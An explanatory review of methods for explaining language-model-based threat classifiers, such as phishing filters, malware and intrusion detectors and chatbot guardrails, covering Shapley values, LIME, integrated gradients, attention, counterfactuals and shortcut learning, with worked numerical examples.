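# Explaining threat classifiers built on language models: techniques and unresolved problems

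## What a threat classifier is and what it means to explain one

A threat classifier labels a piece of digital material, such as an email, a program or a question typed to a chatbot, as harmful or harmless, or by the type of threat it poses. The label given to one input is called a verdict. Early spam and phishing filters used blacklists and hand-written rules, so an administrator could find out why a message was blocked by looking up the rule that stopped it. Machine learning replaced the rules with patterns learned from labelled examples, and many classifiers are now language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. These models compute a verdict through arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers, so there is no rule to look up, and anyone who wants a reason has to reconstruct one from the outside or ask the model to write one.

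People want explanations partly because classifiers' verdicts are often wrong. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested four AI systems on the same 1,500 emails. The most accurate system caught 98% of the phishing emails, but nearly three in ten of the emails it flagged were legitimate. People reviewing those flags need more information than the label "phishing".

### Five classification tasks

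Phishing emails imitate legitimate messages to get the recipient to click a malicious link, open a harmful attachment, give away sensitive information or comply with a fraudulent request. A phishing classifier takes an email as input and labels it "phishing" or "legitimate". In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) wrote matched pairs of phishing and harmless emails for a fictitious company and marked each email for six cues: urgent wording, a link, an attached file, an impersonal greeting, a sender from outside the company and a request for personal details. They put some of these cues into the harmless emails too, because real office mail often contains links and deadlines.

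For malware, the input is a program or a list of features taken from it. A sample might be an Android app that asks for permission to send text messages and contains the address of an unfamiliar server. The label is "malicious" or "benign", or a type of malware such as ransomware. The labels in the training data are judgments. For example, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) built a set of malicious apps from those that at least ten virus scanners had detected.

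Network intrusion detection works on records of traffic, which contain no natural language. *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of a connection from port 57050 on one machine to port 80, the usual port for web traffic, on another. It lists 1,247 bytes in 11 packets going one way and 2,406 bytes in 10 packets coming back, and has 43 fields in all. A detector labels the record "malicious" or "benign".

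A vulnerable-code classifier reads source code, usually one function at a time, and labels it "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". A typical vulnerable function is a C function that copies a string into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the string fits. Long functions are a problem because many models can read only 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, so the line with the flaw may be cut off. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found that about 49% of vulnerable functions exceed that limit.

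A classifier that detects harmful prompts to protect another AI model is called a guardrail. It checks what a user asks a chatbot, or what the chatbot answers, against a safety policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels prompts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names a category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. Its training data pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model does not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

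### Three ways to build one

An encoder classifier turns text into a score. The phishing detector that Sajad (2025) built in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* is a typical case. It uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, with about 66 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The program first splits the email into tokens and puts a special marker token in front of them. The network represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises each vector in the light of all the others, layer after layer. By the last layer, the vector at the marker's position serves as a summary of the whole email. A small output layer converts that vector into one number for each label, called a logit. If a is the logit for "phishing" and b the logit for "legitimate", a function called softmax turns them into a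 probability:

p(phishing) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With a = 2 and b = −1, the probability of phishing is about 0.95, and the classifier flags the email.

A generative classifier writes its verdict as text, which in the simplest case is only a label. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reproduces a standard prompt for this, which lists the unsafe categories, shows the conversation, and instructs the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the content is unsafe, the violated categories on a second. A language model also computes a probability for every token it might write next, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses these probabilities. Its first token names a risk category, and the system compares the model's confidence in that category with a threshold the operator has set. The model then writes an explanation only if someone needs one, for example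 for an audit. Malik and colleagues instead prompted their three language models to write a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason, so the confidence is itself generated text.

The remaining type of classifier generates written reasoning before its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as (R, Y) = f(C, X), where the model f takes a safety policy C and an input X and generates a reasoning trace R, then a verdict Y. Although the trace looks like a ready-made explanation, it can describe a serious harm even when the verdict is "safe".

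The same model can serve in more than one of these types of classifier. The Qwen Team released one version of its guardrail that writes labels and another with an added output layer that scores a chatbot's answer token by token as the chatbot writes it. Language models also explain alerts from detectors that work quite differently. For example, Houssel and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 traffic records marked as malicious and asked the models why.

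### Faithful, plausible and accurate

Suppose a classifier flags an email that asks the recipient to verify a password today and links to a domain the recipient has never seen. Three parts of the email might matter to the classifier: the password request (P), the word "today" (U, for urgency) and the link (L). All three are among the cues that Winokur and colleagues marked. What would a good explanation of the verdict be?

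An explanation can be judged by at least three standards. It is faithful if it describes what produced the classifier's verdict, plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and accurate if its claims about the email and the threat are true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility and criticized many researchers for conflating them. Some papers use "descriptive accuracy" to mean faithfulness, which is different from accuracy as defined here.

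The difference between these standards is clearest when they conflict. Suppose much of the phishing in a company's training data came from a single campaign whose messages all ended with the same footer, a line advertising a free mail service. The classifier has learned to flag that footer. The password email now arrives with the same footer, and the classifier flags it with the explanation "contains a link to an unknown domain". The explanation is accurate, since the email does contain such a link, and plausible, since any analyst would accept it. But it is not faithful, because the classifier still flags the email if the link is deleted and stops flagging it if the footer is deleted.

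The email really was phishing, so the filter's verdict was correct. The errors come later, when the attacker drops the footer and the same link gets past the filter, or when a harmless customer uses the free mail service and their email is flagged.

"Flagged because of the footer" would be faithful but implausible, since most readers would reasonably take it for a malfunction. An explanation can also be plausible and false. In tests by Houssel and colleagues, Llama 3 cited as a sign of attack that a connection came from port 54611, which it called uncommon for legitimate traffic. Computers routinely pick ports in that range for ordinary outgoing connections, but a reader who did not know this might well be convinced.

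Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human reviewers who rate explanations are therefore measuring plausibility. Measuring faithfulness requires some kind of experiment on the model, and deleting the footer is a crude example.

### How realistic the footer is

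Researchers call a feature like the footer a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) formally defines an attribute A as spuriously correlated with a label Y if P(Y | A) differs from P(Y) in the training data. If 40% of all training emails are phishing but 95% of those with the footer are, the footer qualifies. A genuine sign of phishing would also meet this definition. Evertz and colleagues describe spurious features as unrelated to the task itself, and no formula applied to the data can determine whether a feature is unrelated. *UNMASK* also cautions that a trained model may rely on only some of the shortcuts in its training data. Finding the footer in the data therefore does not show that the classifier uses it.

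Real classifiers have also relied on features unrelated to the threat. In 2020 Arp and colleagues trained malware classifiers on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. When the researchers took the malware from Google's store as well, the share of malware that two classifiers caught fell by 12% and 17%.

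They found something similar in VulDeePecker, a neural network for spotting vulnerable code. In its training data, 115 of the 116 code snippets with a memory buffer of size 32 were free of vulnerabilities, and the network relied heavily on such buffer sizes. At the same false alarm rate, a much simpler model that looked only at short runs of tokens caught 96% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 82% for the network. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) later showed that a simple classifier could score highly on vulnerability data using only word counts.

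These systems are older, but the problem persists with larger models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined harmful-prompt classifiers built on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers the model computes as it reads. Using features extracted from those activations, a simple classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts also overlapped far more than expected by chance with the directions that identified datasets. These results suggest that the dataset's identity drives the verdicts but, as the paper acknowledges, do not prove it.

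### Kinds of explanation, and who wants them

A local explanation concerns one verdict ("This email was flagged because of its footer"), while a global one describes how the classifier behaves in general ("This classifier flags nearly anything with that footer"). Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) use these terms in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security. Counting what recurs across local explanations can produce a global one. For VulDeePecker, Arp and colleagues scored how much each token in a snippet mattered to the verdict, kept the ten highest, and tallied the results over the whole training set. A placeholder for a number made the top ten in 71% of snippets, a pattern that no single snippet would have revealed.

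Explanations also differ in where they come from. Post hoc explanations come from a separate method applied to a finished classifier. The usual examples are LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each part of the input moved the score. Built-in explanations come from the classifier itself, which is designed to produce them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives an encoder two output layers, one that labels the whole prompt and one that marks the words behind the label. The second layer should mark "kill" as unsafe in "How to kill someone?" but not in "How to kill a computer process?".

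Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a built-in explanation is faithful, and the two-layer guardrail shows why. The layer that marks words was trained on examples in which another model, GPT-4o mini, had picked out the telling words. It could in principle produce sensible highlights while the decision made in the layer beside it depended on something else. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested. Islam and Surdeanu did this and report that their explanations are faithful.

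Which of these explanations is useful depends on the reader. A security analyst may face thousands of alerts and wants to confirm or dismiss each one quickly and, if the threat is real, to learn how the attacker got in (*Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, 2026). Banstola, Irving and colleagues did fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's security team and found that analysts used an AI assistant's reports mainly when they could easily verify the evidence (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). An end user wants to know in plain words what is wrong with an email and what to do about it. A developer wants to know whether the classifier relies on features relevant to the threat, so they can fix it if it doesn't. An auditor wants to check that the grounds for blocking a prompt comply with the organisation's policy and the law.

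The explanation that cited the link would be adequate for the end user, since it tells them not to click. The analyst could check it and close the case correctly. But the developer who believed it would leave the footer in the training data, and the auditor would approve a rule the classifier does not follow.

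## Measuring which parts of the input drove the verdict

A developer can test whether the footer drove the verdict by deleting it and running the classifier again. Attribution methods extend this experiment to every part of the input. They give each word or feature a number, called its attribution, that measures how far it moved the score up or down.

The simplest method, known as leave-one-out, deletes one part at a time and records each drop. It goes wrong when parts work together. Take the password email again, without the footer but with its password request (P), the word "today" (U) and the link (L). Suppose a classifier gives its eight possible versions these probabilities:

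| Parts left in the email | Probability of phishing |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| P | 0.30 |
| U | 0.10 |
| L | 0.40 |
| P and U | 0.45 |
| P and L | 0.90 |
| U and L | 0.50 |
| P, U and L | 0.95 |

Deleting the link from the full email lowers the probability by 0.50, deleting the password request lowers it by 0.45, and deleting "today" lowers it by 0.05. The drops add up to 1.00, yet the full email scores only 0.90 more than the empty one, so some of the credit is counted twice under leave-one-out. The opposite error occurs when an email contains two suspicious links and either is enough to flag it. Deleting one link changes nothing because the other remains, so both links get an attribution of zero.

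### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid both errors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier uses in machine learning together under the name SHAP. The players are now the parts of the input, and the winnings are the rise in the score. To calculate the values, start with the empty email, add the parts one at a time and note how much each one raises the probability. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

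| Order | P adds | U adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, U, L | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| P, L, U | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| U, P, L | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| U, L, P | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| L, P, U | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| L, U, P | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.45 |

The averages sum to 0.90, which is exactly the gap between the empty email and the full one. The general formula does the same calculation by sets instead of orders:

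φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain part i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For the password request this gives 1/3 × 0.25 + 1/6 × 0.35 + 1/6 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.45 = 0.375.

Lundberg and Lee list three properties that attributions should have. The attributions and the score of the empty input should add up to the model's output. A part that is missing from the input should get zero. If a classifier changes so that some part adds at least as much to the score as before in every combination of the other parts, that part's attribution should not fall. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three among methods that explain a score as a sum.

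The values still don't show how the parts combine. On its own, the password request adds 0.25 to the empty email's score and the link adds 0.35, for a total of 0.60, but together they add 0.85. The extra 0.25 appears only when an email both asks for a password and offers somewhere to type it, and the Shapley calculation spreads this bonus over the individual parts. A classifier that simply added 0.375, 0.075 and 0.45 to a starting score of 0.05 would get identical attributions. But it would give an email with only the link a score of 0.50, while the classifier in the table gives it 0.40. An analyst who concluded from the attributions that unfamiliar links are the main problem would miss that the classifier in the table reacts mostly to the combination.

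Computing exact Shapley values usually takes too many runs of the classifier. An email split into three parts has eight versions, but one split into twenty has more than a million, so programs use a sample. Sajad, for example, limited SHAP to 500 runs of the DistilBERT phishing detector per email. Scoring an email with parts missing is also difficult. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score over all inputs that share the parts in S. Because this average is very hard to estimate for real text, many implementations assume that the parts of an input occur independently and fill the gaps with material from any other input, even though the words in an email clearly depend on each other.

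### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", gets its numbers by fitting a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the assumption that even a complicated classifier behaves almost linearly in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain a verdict on an email, LIME makes many copies with random words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It weights the copies by how close they are to the original. Then it looks for the linear formula g that best predicts the classifier's scores from the words that are present, by minimising

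Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z'))²

The sum runs over the copies z. The classifier's score for a copy is f(z), and z' is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy keeps. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D(x, z) is the copy's distance from the original email x and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues limit g to a fixed number of words to keep the result readable.

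The result depends on σ. If σ is so large that all eight versions of the running email have equal weight, the best formula gives P 0.3875, U 0.0875 and L 0.4625. If σ is so small that only the full email and the copies with one part missing count, it gives 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, the same as leave-one-out. With equal weights, the formula also predicts 0.925 for the full email, which the classifier scored at 0.95.

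Lundberg and Lee pointed out that Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the weights by rule of thumb, and they derived weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. For an email with three parts, these weights force the formula to be exact for the empty and the full email and give equal weight to the six versions with one or two parts. The regression again returns 0.375, 0.075 and 0.45.

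Because LIME removes words at random, two runs on the same email can also give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME. Using more altered copies of the email reduces the variation between runs but takes longer; Sajad used 1,000 copies per email.

### Integrated gradients

SHAP and LIME need only the classifier's scores, but integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals to compute gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one number in the input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead, because small changes hardly move a score that is already near its upper or lower limit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.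 At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone raised the function to 1.

They solve this by collecting slopes along the whole way from a neutral input, the baseline, to the real one. For an email, the program first sets the vector of every token to zeros. It then moves all the vectors towards their real values in small equal steps and computes the gradient at each step. Finally it averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance travelled:

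IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i ] dα

F is the classifier's score, x the real input, x' the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. The attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x'), and if the sum is off, the calculation needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5%.

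The choice of baseline is an assumption, and a row of zero vectors does not correspond to any real text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero baseline by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector is a natural limit for an unimportant word.

Integrated gradients can also differ from Shapley values on very simple functions. One example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Neither number can raise the minimum without the other, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the entire score, because x₁ is the smaller number throughout the straight path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. They also say their method does not deal with interactions between features,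 so it would not reveal the bonus for a password request with a link either.

### The dispute over attention

The attention weights in models such as BERT look like ready-made attributions. In every layer, the network updates each token's vector with an average of information from the tokens in the text, weighted by attention. The weights sum to 1. The argument for reading them as an explanation is that a word with a larger weight contributes more to the average, on which the verdict depends. The weights also come from the model itself rather than from an approximation fitted afterwards, and they require no extra computation.

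Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this argument on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. In one negative review, the network's attention fell on the word "waste". The researchers constructed other weights that emphasised "was", left the rest of the network unchanged and got essentially the same prediction.

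Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They objected that a network learns its attention together with all its other parameters, so weights swapped in by hand do not belong to any trained model. They also argued that attention can be one of several valid explanations, so finding another does not refute it.

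Their experiments partly supported their argument. On news articles, a network forced to weight all words equally performed almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms). Such a task cannot settle whether attention explains anything, because learned attention barely improves performance. They then trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention changed less drastically than in Jain and Wallace's examples. When used to guide a much simpler model on film reviews, the original attention gave an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.700 for the altered attention. On one medical task, however, the two did equally well.

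The dispute was never settled, and the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered a resolution unlikely any time soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks on which attention correlates well with other measures and tested whether it improved people's trust in and reliance on a model. They concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation even on those tasks, though this finding concerns usefulness rather than faithfulness.

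A more practical objection, from work on newer models, is that some tokens attract enormous attention while carrying almost no information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews research on these tokens. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the attention heads, the units that compute the weights. In BERT-like models, the markers at the start and end of a text attract this attention. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, combined the attention of all six layers of a DistilBERT phishing detector and found it spread over these markers and ordinary words rather than concentrated on obvious phishing terms. An attention map can therefore suggest which words to experiment on, but on its own it is weak evidence of what drove a verdict.

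### Counterfactuals

Attributions divide a score among parts of the input, whereas a counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that flips the verdict. Formally, it is given by the input x* that minimises the distance d(x, x*) while receiving a different verdict from x. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), which describes an intrusion detector for networked medical devices, offers counterfactuals alongside SHAP and LIME and recommends them for auditing false alarms and missed attacks.

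Suppose the filter in the running example flags every email with a probability above 0.6. Deleting the link lowers the email's probability to 0.45, and deleting the password request lowers it to 0.50. Either deletion alone reverses the verdict, so each is a counterfactual. Deleting "today" leaves the probability at 0.90, so the email is still flagged. The link has a higher attribution than the password request, but if each deletion counts as one change, the two counterfactuals are equally small. A counterfactual is easier to put into words than an attribution. A reader can understand "Without the link, this email would have reached you" without knowing about probabilities, although this explanation leaves out that the password request was just as necessary.

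A counterfactual can reveal something about real malware only if the altered program still runs and does its damage. Removing a piece of a program may stop it from running, whereas an email missing a sentence is still an email. Suppose a classifier stops flagging an Android app after someone removes the app's permission to send text messages. If the app makes money by sending expensive texts, the altered version is harmless and the new verdict is correct. If the altered app crashes on opening, the experiment only shows how the classifier treats a file that no attacker would distribute.

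Network records have to obey rules too. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) list some of them in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. A connection cannot have a negative duration, an average packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest, and TCP-only flags must be zero in traffic that uses another protocol. The researchers then attacked neural-network detectors with small changes meant to flip the verdict. One standard attack succeeded in 63.7% of attempts, but in only 51.5% after a program repaired the altered records to comply with the rules. Some verdicts had flipped only because the record had become impossible. Compliance is a minimum requirement, because a record can satisfy every listed rule and still not match any traffic that a real machine could send.

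### What studies of threat classifiers have done

Many studies of threat classifiers compute attributions, print the top features and judge whether they look sensible. *Interpretable Ransomware Detection Using Hybrid Large Language Models* (Ngoie, Wa Nkongolo and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it reports its data in enough detail to check. The researchers trained the encoder models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa to detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Their two datasets contained measurements of network traffic and programs' memory use rather than text, so they divided each measurement into ranges and gave each range an invented word, such as cpu_usage_bin_3. Each record became a sentence of these words. Using about 2,500 records, 80% of them for training, they obtained accuracies between 77% and 79%.

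For ransomware, LIME and SHAP ranked different features first in each of the three models. In BERT, LIME's top feature was a range of network ports, while SHAP's was rwxc_bin_0, the lowest range for a count of memory permissions. In DeBERTa, LIME ranked rwxc_bin_0 first and SHAP ranked a range of dollar amounts first. The paper interprets rwxc_bin_0 as the absence of normal file operations and concludes that the models rely on meaningful signs of ransomware.

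The paper's statistics make this doubtful. The count averages 0.087 per record, so at most 9% of records can have a count of one or more, and at least 91% must contain the same token, rwxc_bin_0. A token that common can do little to separate ransomware from harmless activity. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a positive SHAP value points towards ransomware or away from it.

The merged data may also contain a shortcut. Each dataset lacked the other's columns, and the researchers filled the gaps with median values. These values can reveal which dataset a record came from. If ransomware was more common in one dataset, a model could score well by recognising the filler values, and its attributions would still list plausible features such as "file operations". The researchers did not test for this.

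*Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System with SHAP and LIME* (2025) converted traffic data into vectors, fine-tuned RoBERTa on them and used SHAP and LIME to determine which features mattered. According to the abstract, the results clarify the rationale behind a decision, but it mentions no test of whether they do. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compared four methods' attributions for an LSTM with five features that security analysts had named. All five were significant with every method, though their order varied. Agreement with experts is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but a model can also classify traffic correctly for reasons that no expert would name.

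For phishing, Sajad compared LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on one email and two altered copies, one with misspelled words and the other with a suspicious word removed. Sajad judged the results by eye and did not measure stability. Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained DistilBERT and a simple word-frequency classifier on 82,255 emails and used LIME and SHAP to find out why both failed on manipulated messages. The two classifiers had no top features in common. The simple one relied on words such as "click" and "account", while DistilBERT's attributions were spread over names and context-dependent words. Ahmed and Pourmoafi treat these results as supporting evidence and state that they do not prove how the models reason.

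In a deletion test, researchers remove the parts of the input that an explanation cites and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Sajad's comparison contains part of such a test. Sajad removed an influential word from each copy and recorded the new confidence, but misspelled other words at the same time, so the effect of the deletion alone is unknown. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested attributions more directly, on detectors that are not language models, by replacing the top-ranked features with average values. For neural networks, SHAP's attributions correlated much more strongly with the changes in the model's output than LIME's did (0.63 versus 0.28 on average).

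### Why the methods disagree

Sajad's email is a typical phishing message about unauthorised activity on the recipient's account. For the ordinary DistilBERT model, all three methods rank the word "your" first. For "team", LIME gives a score of −0.016, which is evidence against phishing, but integrated gradients gives +0.115, which is evidence for it. Small edits to the email can also reverse a single method's attribution. After a few misspellings and the deletion of "security", the model's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, but the integrated-gradients attribution for "your" went from +0.14 to −0.49. That attribution stayed positive in a version of the model that Sajad had trained to withstand such changes.

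Explanation methods commonly disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation of −0.137 between LIME and SHAP for one neural network, so features ranked high by one method tended slightly to be ranked low by the other.

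Part of the disagreement is noise from random sampling, but most of it would remain with unlimited computing time because the methods define importance differently. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences to choices such as the baseline and how to define an absent feature. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, and that researchers should report the assumptions behind each.

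When words are correlated, their Shapley values depend on how the program fills in missing words. Suppose "verify" and "account" always occur together, half of all emails contain the pair, and the classifier looks only at "verify", scoring an email 0.90 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. If v(S) is an average over real emails, knowing that an email contains "account" is as informative as knowing that it contains "verify", so each word gets a Shapley value of 0.225 in an email that contains both. If the program instead fills in missing words independently, it also scores emails that contain "account" without "verify". Because "account" doesn't affect those scores, it gets 0 and "verify" gets 0.45. The second result describes the classifier better, but it relies on emails that never occur, and critics object that a model's behaviour on such unnatural inputs may mean little. The equal split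 describes the emails better but would mislead a developer about which words the classifier uses.

Attributions may also attach to fragments of words, because tokens can be fragments. In Sajad's results, SHAP lists "es" and "cala", both pieces of "escalation", among the top ten. When someone misspells "account" with a zero, LIME scores the whole word and SHAP scores "acc", so the two lists contain different units. Adding up the scores of each word's fragments makes the lists easier to read and compare.

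Two methods that share an assumption can also share the errors it causes, so agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, had a correlation of 0.97 on one dataset after the researchers gave them the same kind of baseline.

### Finding shortcuts in the training data

Attribution is most useful when it reveals that an irrelevant word influenced the verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheist group. Deleting the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier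 then relied on the names of frequent posters.

Using integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues similarly found that a model for sorting questions treated the name "charles" as a sign that the answer would be yes or no. The flaws of attribution methods matter less in cases like these, because the developer can check the attribution in an afternoon by counting how often the word occurs with each label, removing it, retraining the classifier and seeing what changes.

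Phishing researchers have particular reason to check which parts of an email drove the verdict, because their harmless and malicious examples often come from different archives. Both kinds are hard to obtain from the same place. According to *A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective* (2019), the most popular sources were the Nazario archive for phishing and the SpamAssassin archive for legitimate mail. *Catching the Phish* (2019) used that combination and also paired Nazario with emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The practice has continued with language models, several of which *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) fine-tuned on 2,500 Enron emails and 2,500 Nazario emails.

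When the phishing and harmless emails come from different archives, anything that identifies the archive also identifies the label. The phishing emails in the 2025 study date from 2015 or later, more than a decade after the harmless ones. A classifier could get nearly everything right by recognising Enron employees' names, the software of the period or traces of how the archive was prepared. *A Comprehensive Reexamination* notes, for instance, that many Enron emails have incomplete headers and that some addresses are disguised. Testing on held-out emails from the same two archives would not expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

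Mixing more archives helps only in part. *SecureNet* (2024) used a dataset with legitimate mail from several archives, but the phishing it added still came from Nazario. Ahmed and Pourmoafi combined six archives, but Enron supplied only legitimate mail and two others supplied only phishing or fraud. DistilBERT reached 99% accuracy on held-out emails from these archives and 64% on 275 manipulated emails from elsewhere. Most of its errors on the manipulated emails were false alarms, as it flagged 85 of the 112 legitimate messages. The manipulation may explain this, or the classifier may have learned what harmless mail looks like in its own archives and treated everything unfamiliar as phishing. The names among DistilBERT's top features are consistent with the second explanation but don't prove it.

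A list of the words with the highest attributions can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut is a word. A classifier may instead rely on an email's age or a company's house style, which show up in hundreds of small choices of vocabulary and punctuation, each with a tiny attribution. To find such a shortcut, a developer has to test the classifier on harmless and malicious mail from the same source.

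## Why a generated verdict is harder to explain than a score

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all explain a number, which an encoder classifier outputs directly. A generative classifier outputs text, so anyone who wants an attribution must first choose which number to take from it, and different choices give different explanations.

### Choosing what to explain

Suppose a generative classifier may call the password email either "phishing" or "a scam". The probabilities of these labels are 0.60 and 0.35 with the link in the email, and 0.30 and 0.60 without it. For the word "phishing", the link gets an attribution of 0.30 and looks important. But the total probability that the model calls the email dangerous, in either wording, only falls from 0.95 to 0.90 without the link, so the link mostly changed the name the model gave to the threat. A person asking why the filter blocked the email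 cares about the change in the total, but computing it requires a list of every wording the model might use for the same verdict, and no such list is complete for free text.

A label may also consist of several tokens. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes Llama models that split "SUPPORTS" into three tokens and "REFUTES" into two. The log-probability of such a label is a sum over its tokens, each given the ones before it:

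log p(label | x) = Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Reading only the first token can pick out the wrong label. Suppose a malware classifier gives "ran" a probability of 0.50 and "tro" 0.45 as the first token. If "ran" continues as "ransomware" only 80% of the time, while "tro" always becomes "trojan", then "trojan" is the more likely label, at 0.45 against 0.40. Such reversals occurred in the Llama experiments, but rarely.

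A model may also begin its answer with something other than a label. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned models actually wrote to multiple-choice questions. The two often disagreed, and the paper warns especially about sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise advised against relying on the first token alone. A guardrail trained to start every answer with a label should have this problem less often, but a general-purpose chatbot asked to classify a harmful prompt may well begin with an apology.

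The remaining option is to explain the whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens. An answer with reasons might have sixty tokens, one or two of which state the verdict. If the answer names the domain in the link, deleting the link makes that name very unlikely, and the total drops sharply even if the model would still have flagged the email. The link then gets a high attribution because the answer copied its domain.

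### One trace among many

If the classifier reasons before it answers, the verdict also depends on which reasoning trace it happens to write. Models usually sample their tokens at random according to the probabilities, so the same email can produce different traces. The probability of a verdict Y for an input X is an average over all of them:

p(Y | X) = Σ_R p(R | X) × p(Y | R, X)

Suppose that in 70% of the traces for the password email, the model focuses on the link and then gives "phishing" a probability of 0.98. In the other 30%, it treats the email as a routine notice and gives "phishing" a probability of 0.20. The overall probability of "phishing" is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.746. An analyst who sees only a trace about the link gets an account of the first case, but can't tell from it that the model treats the email as routine in 30% of runs.

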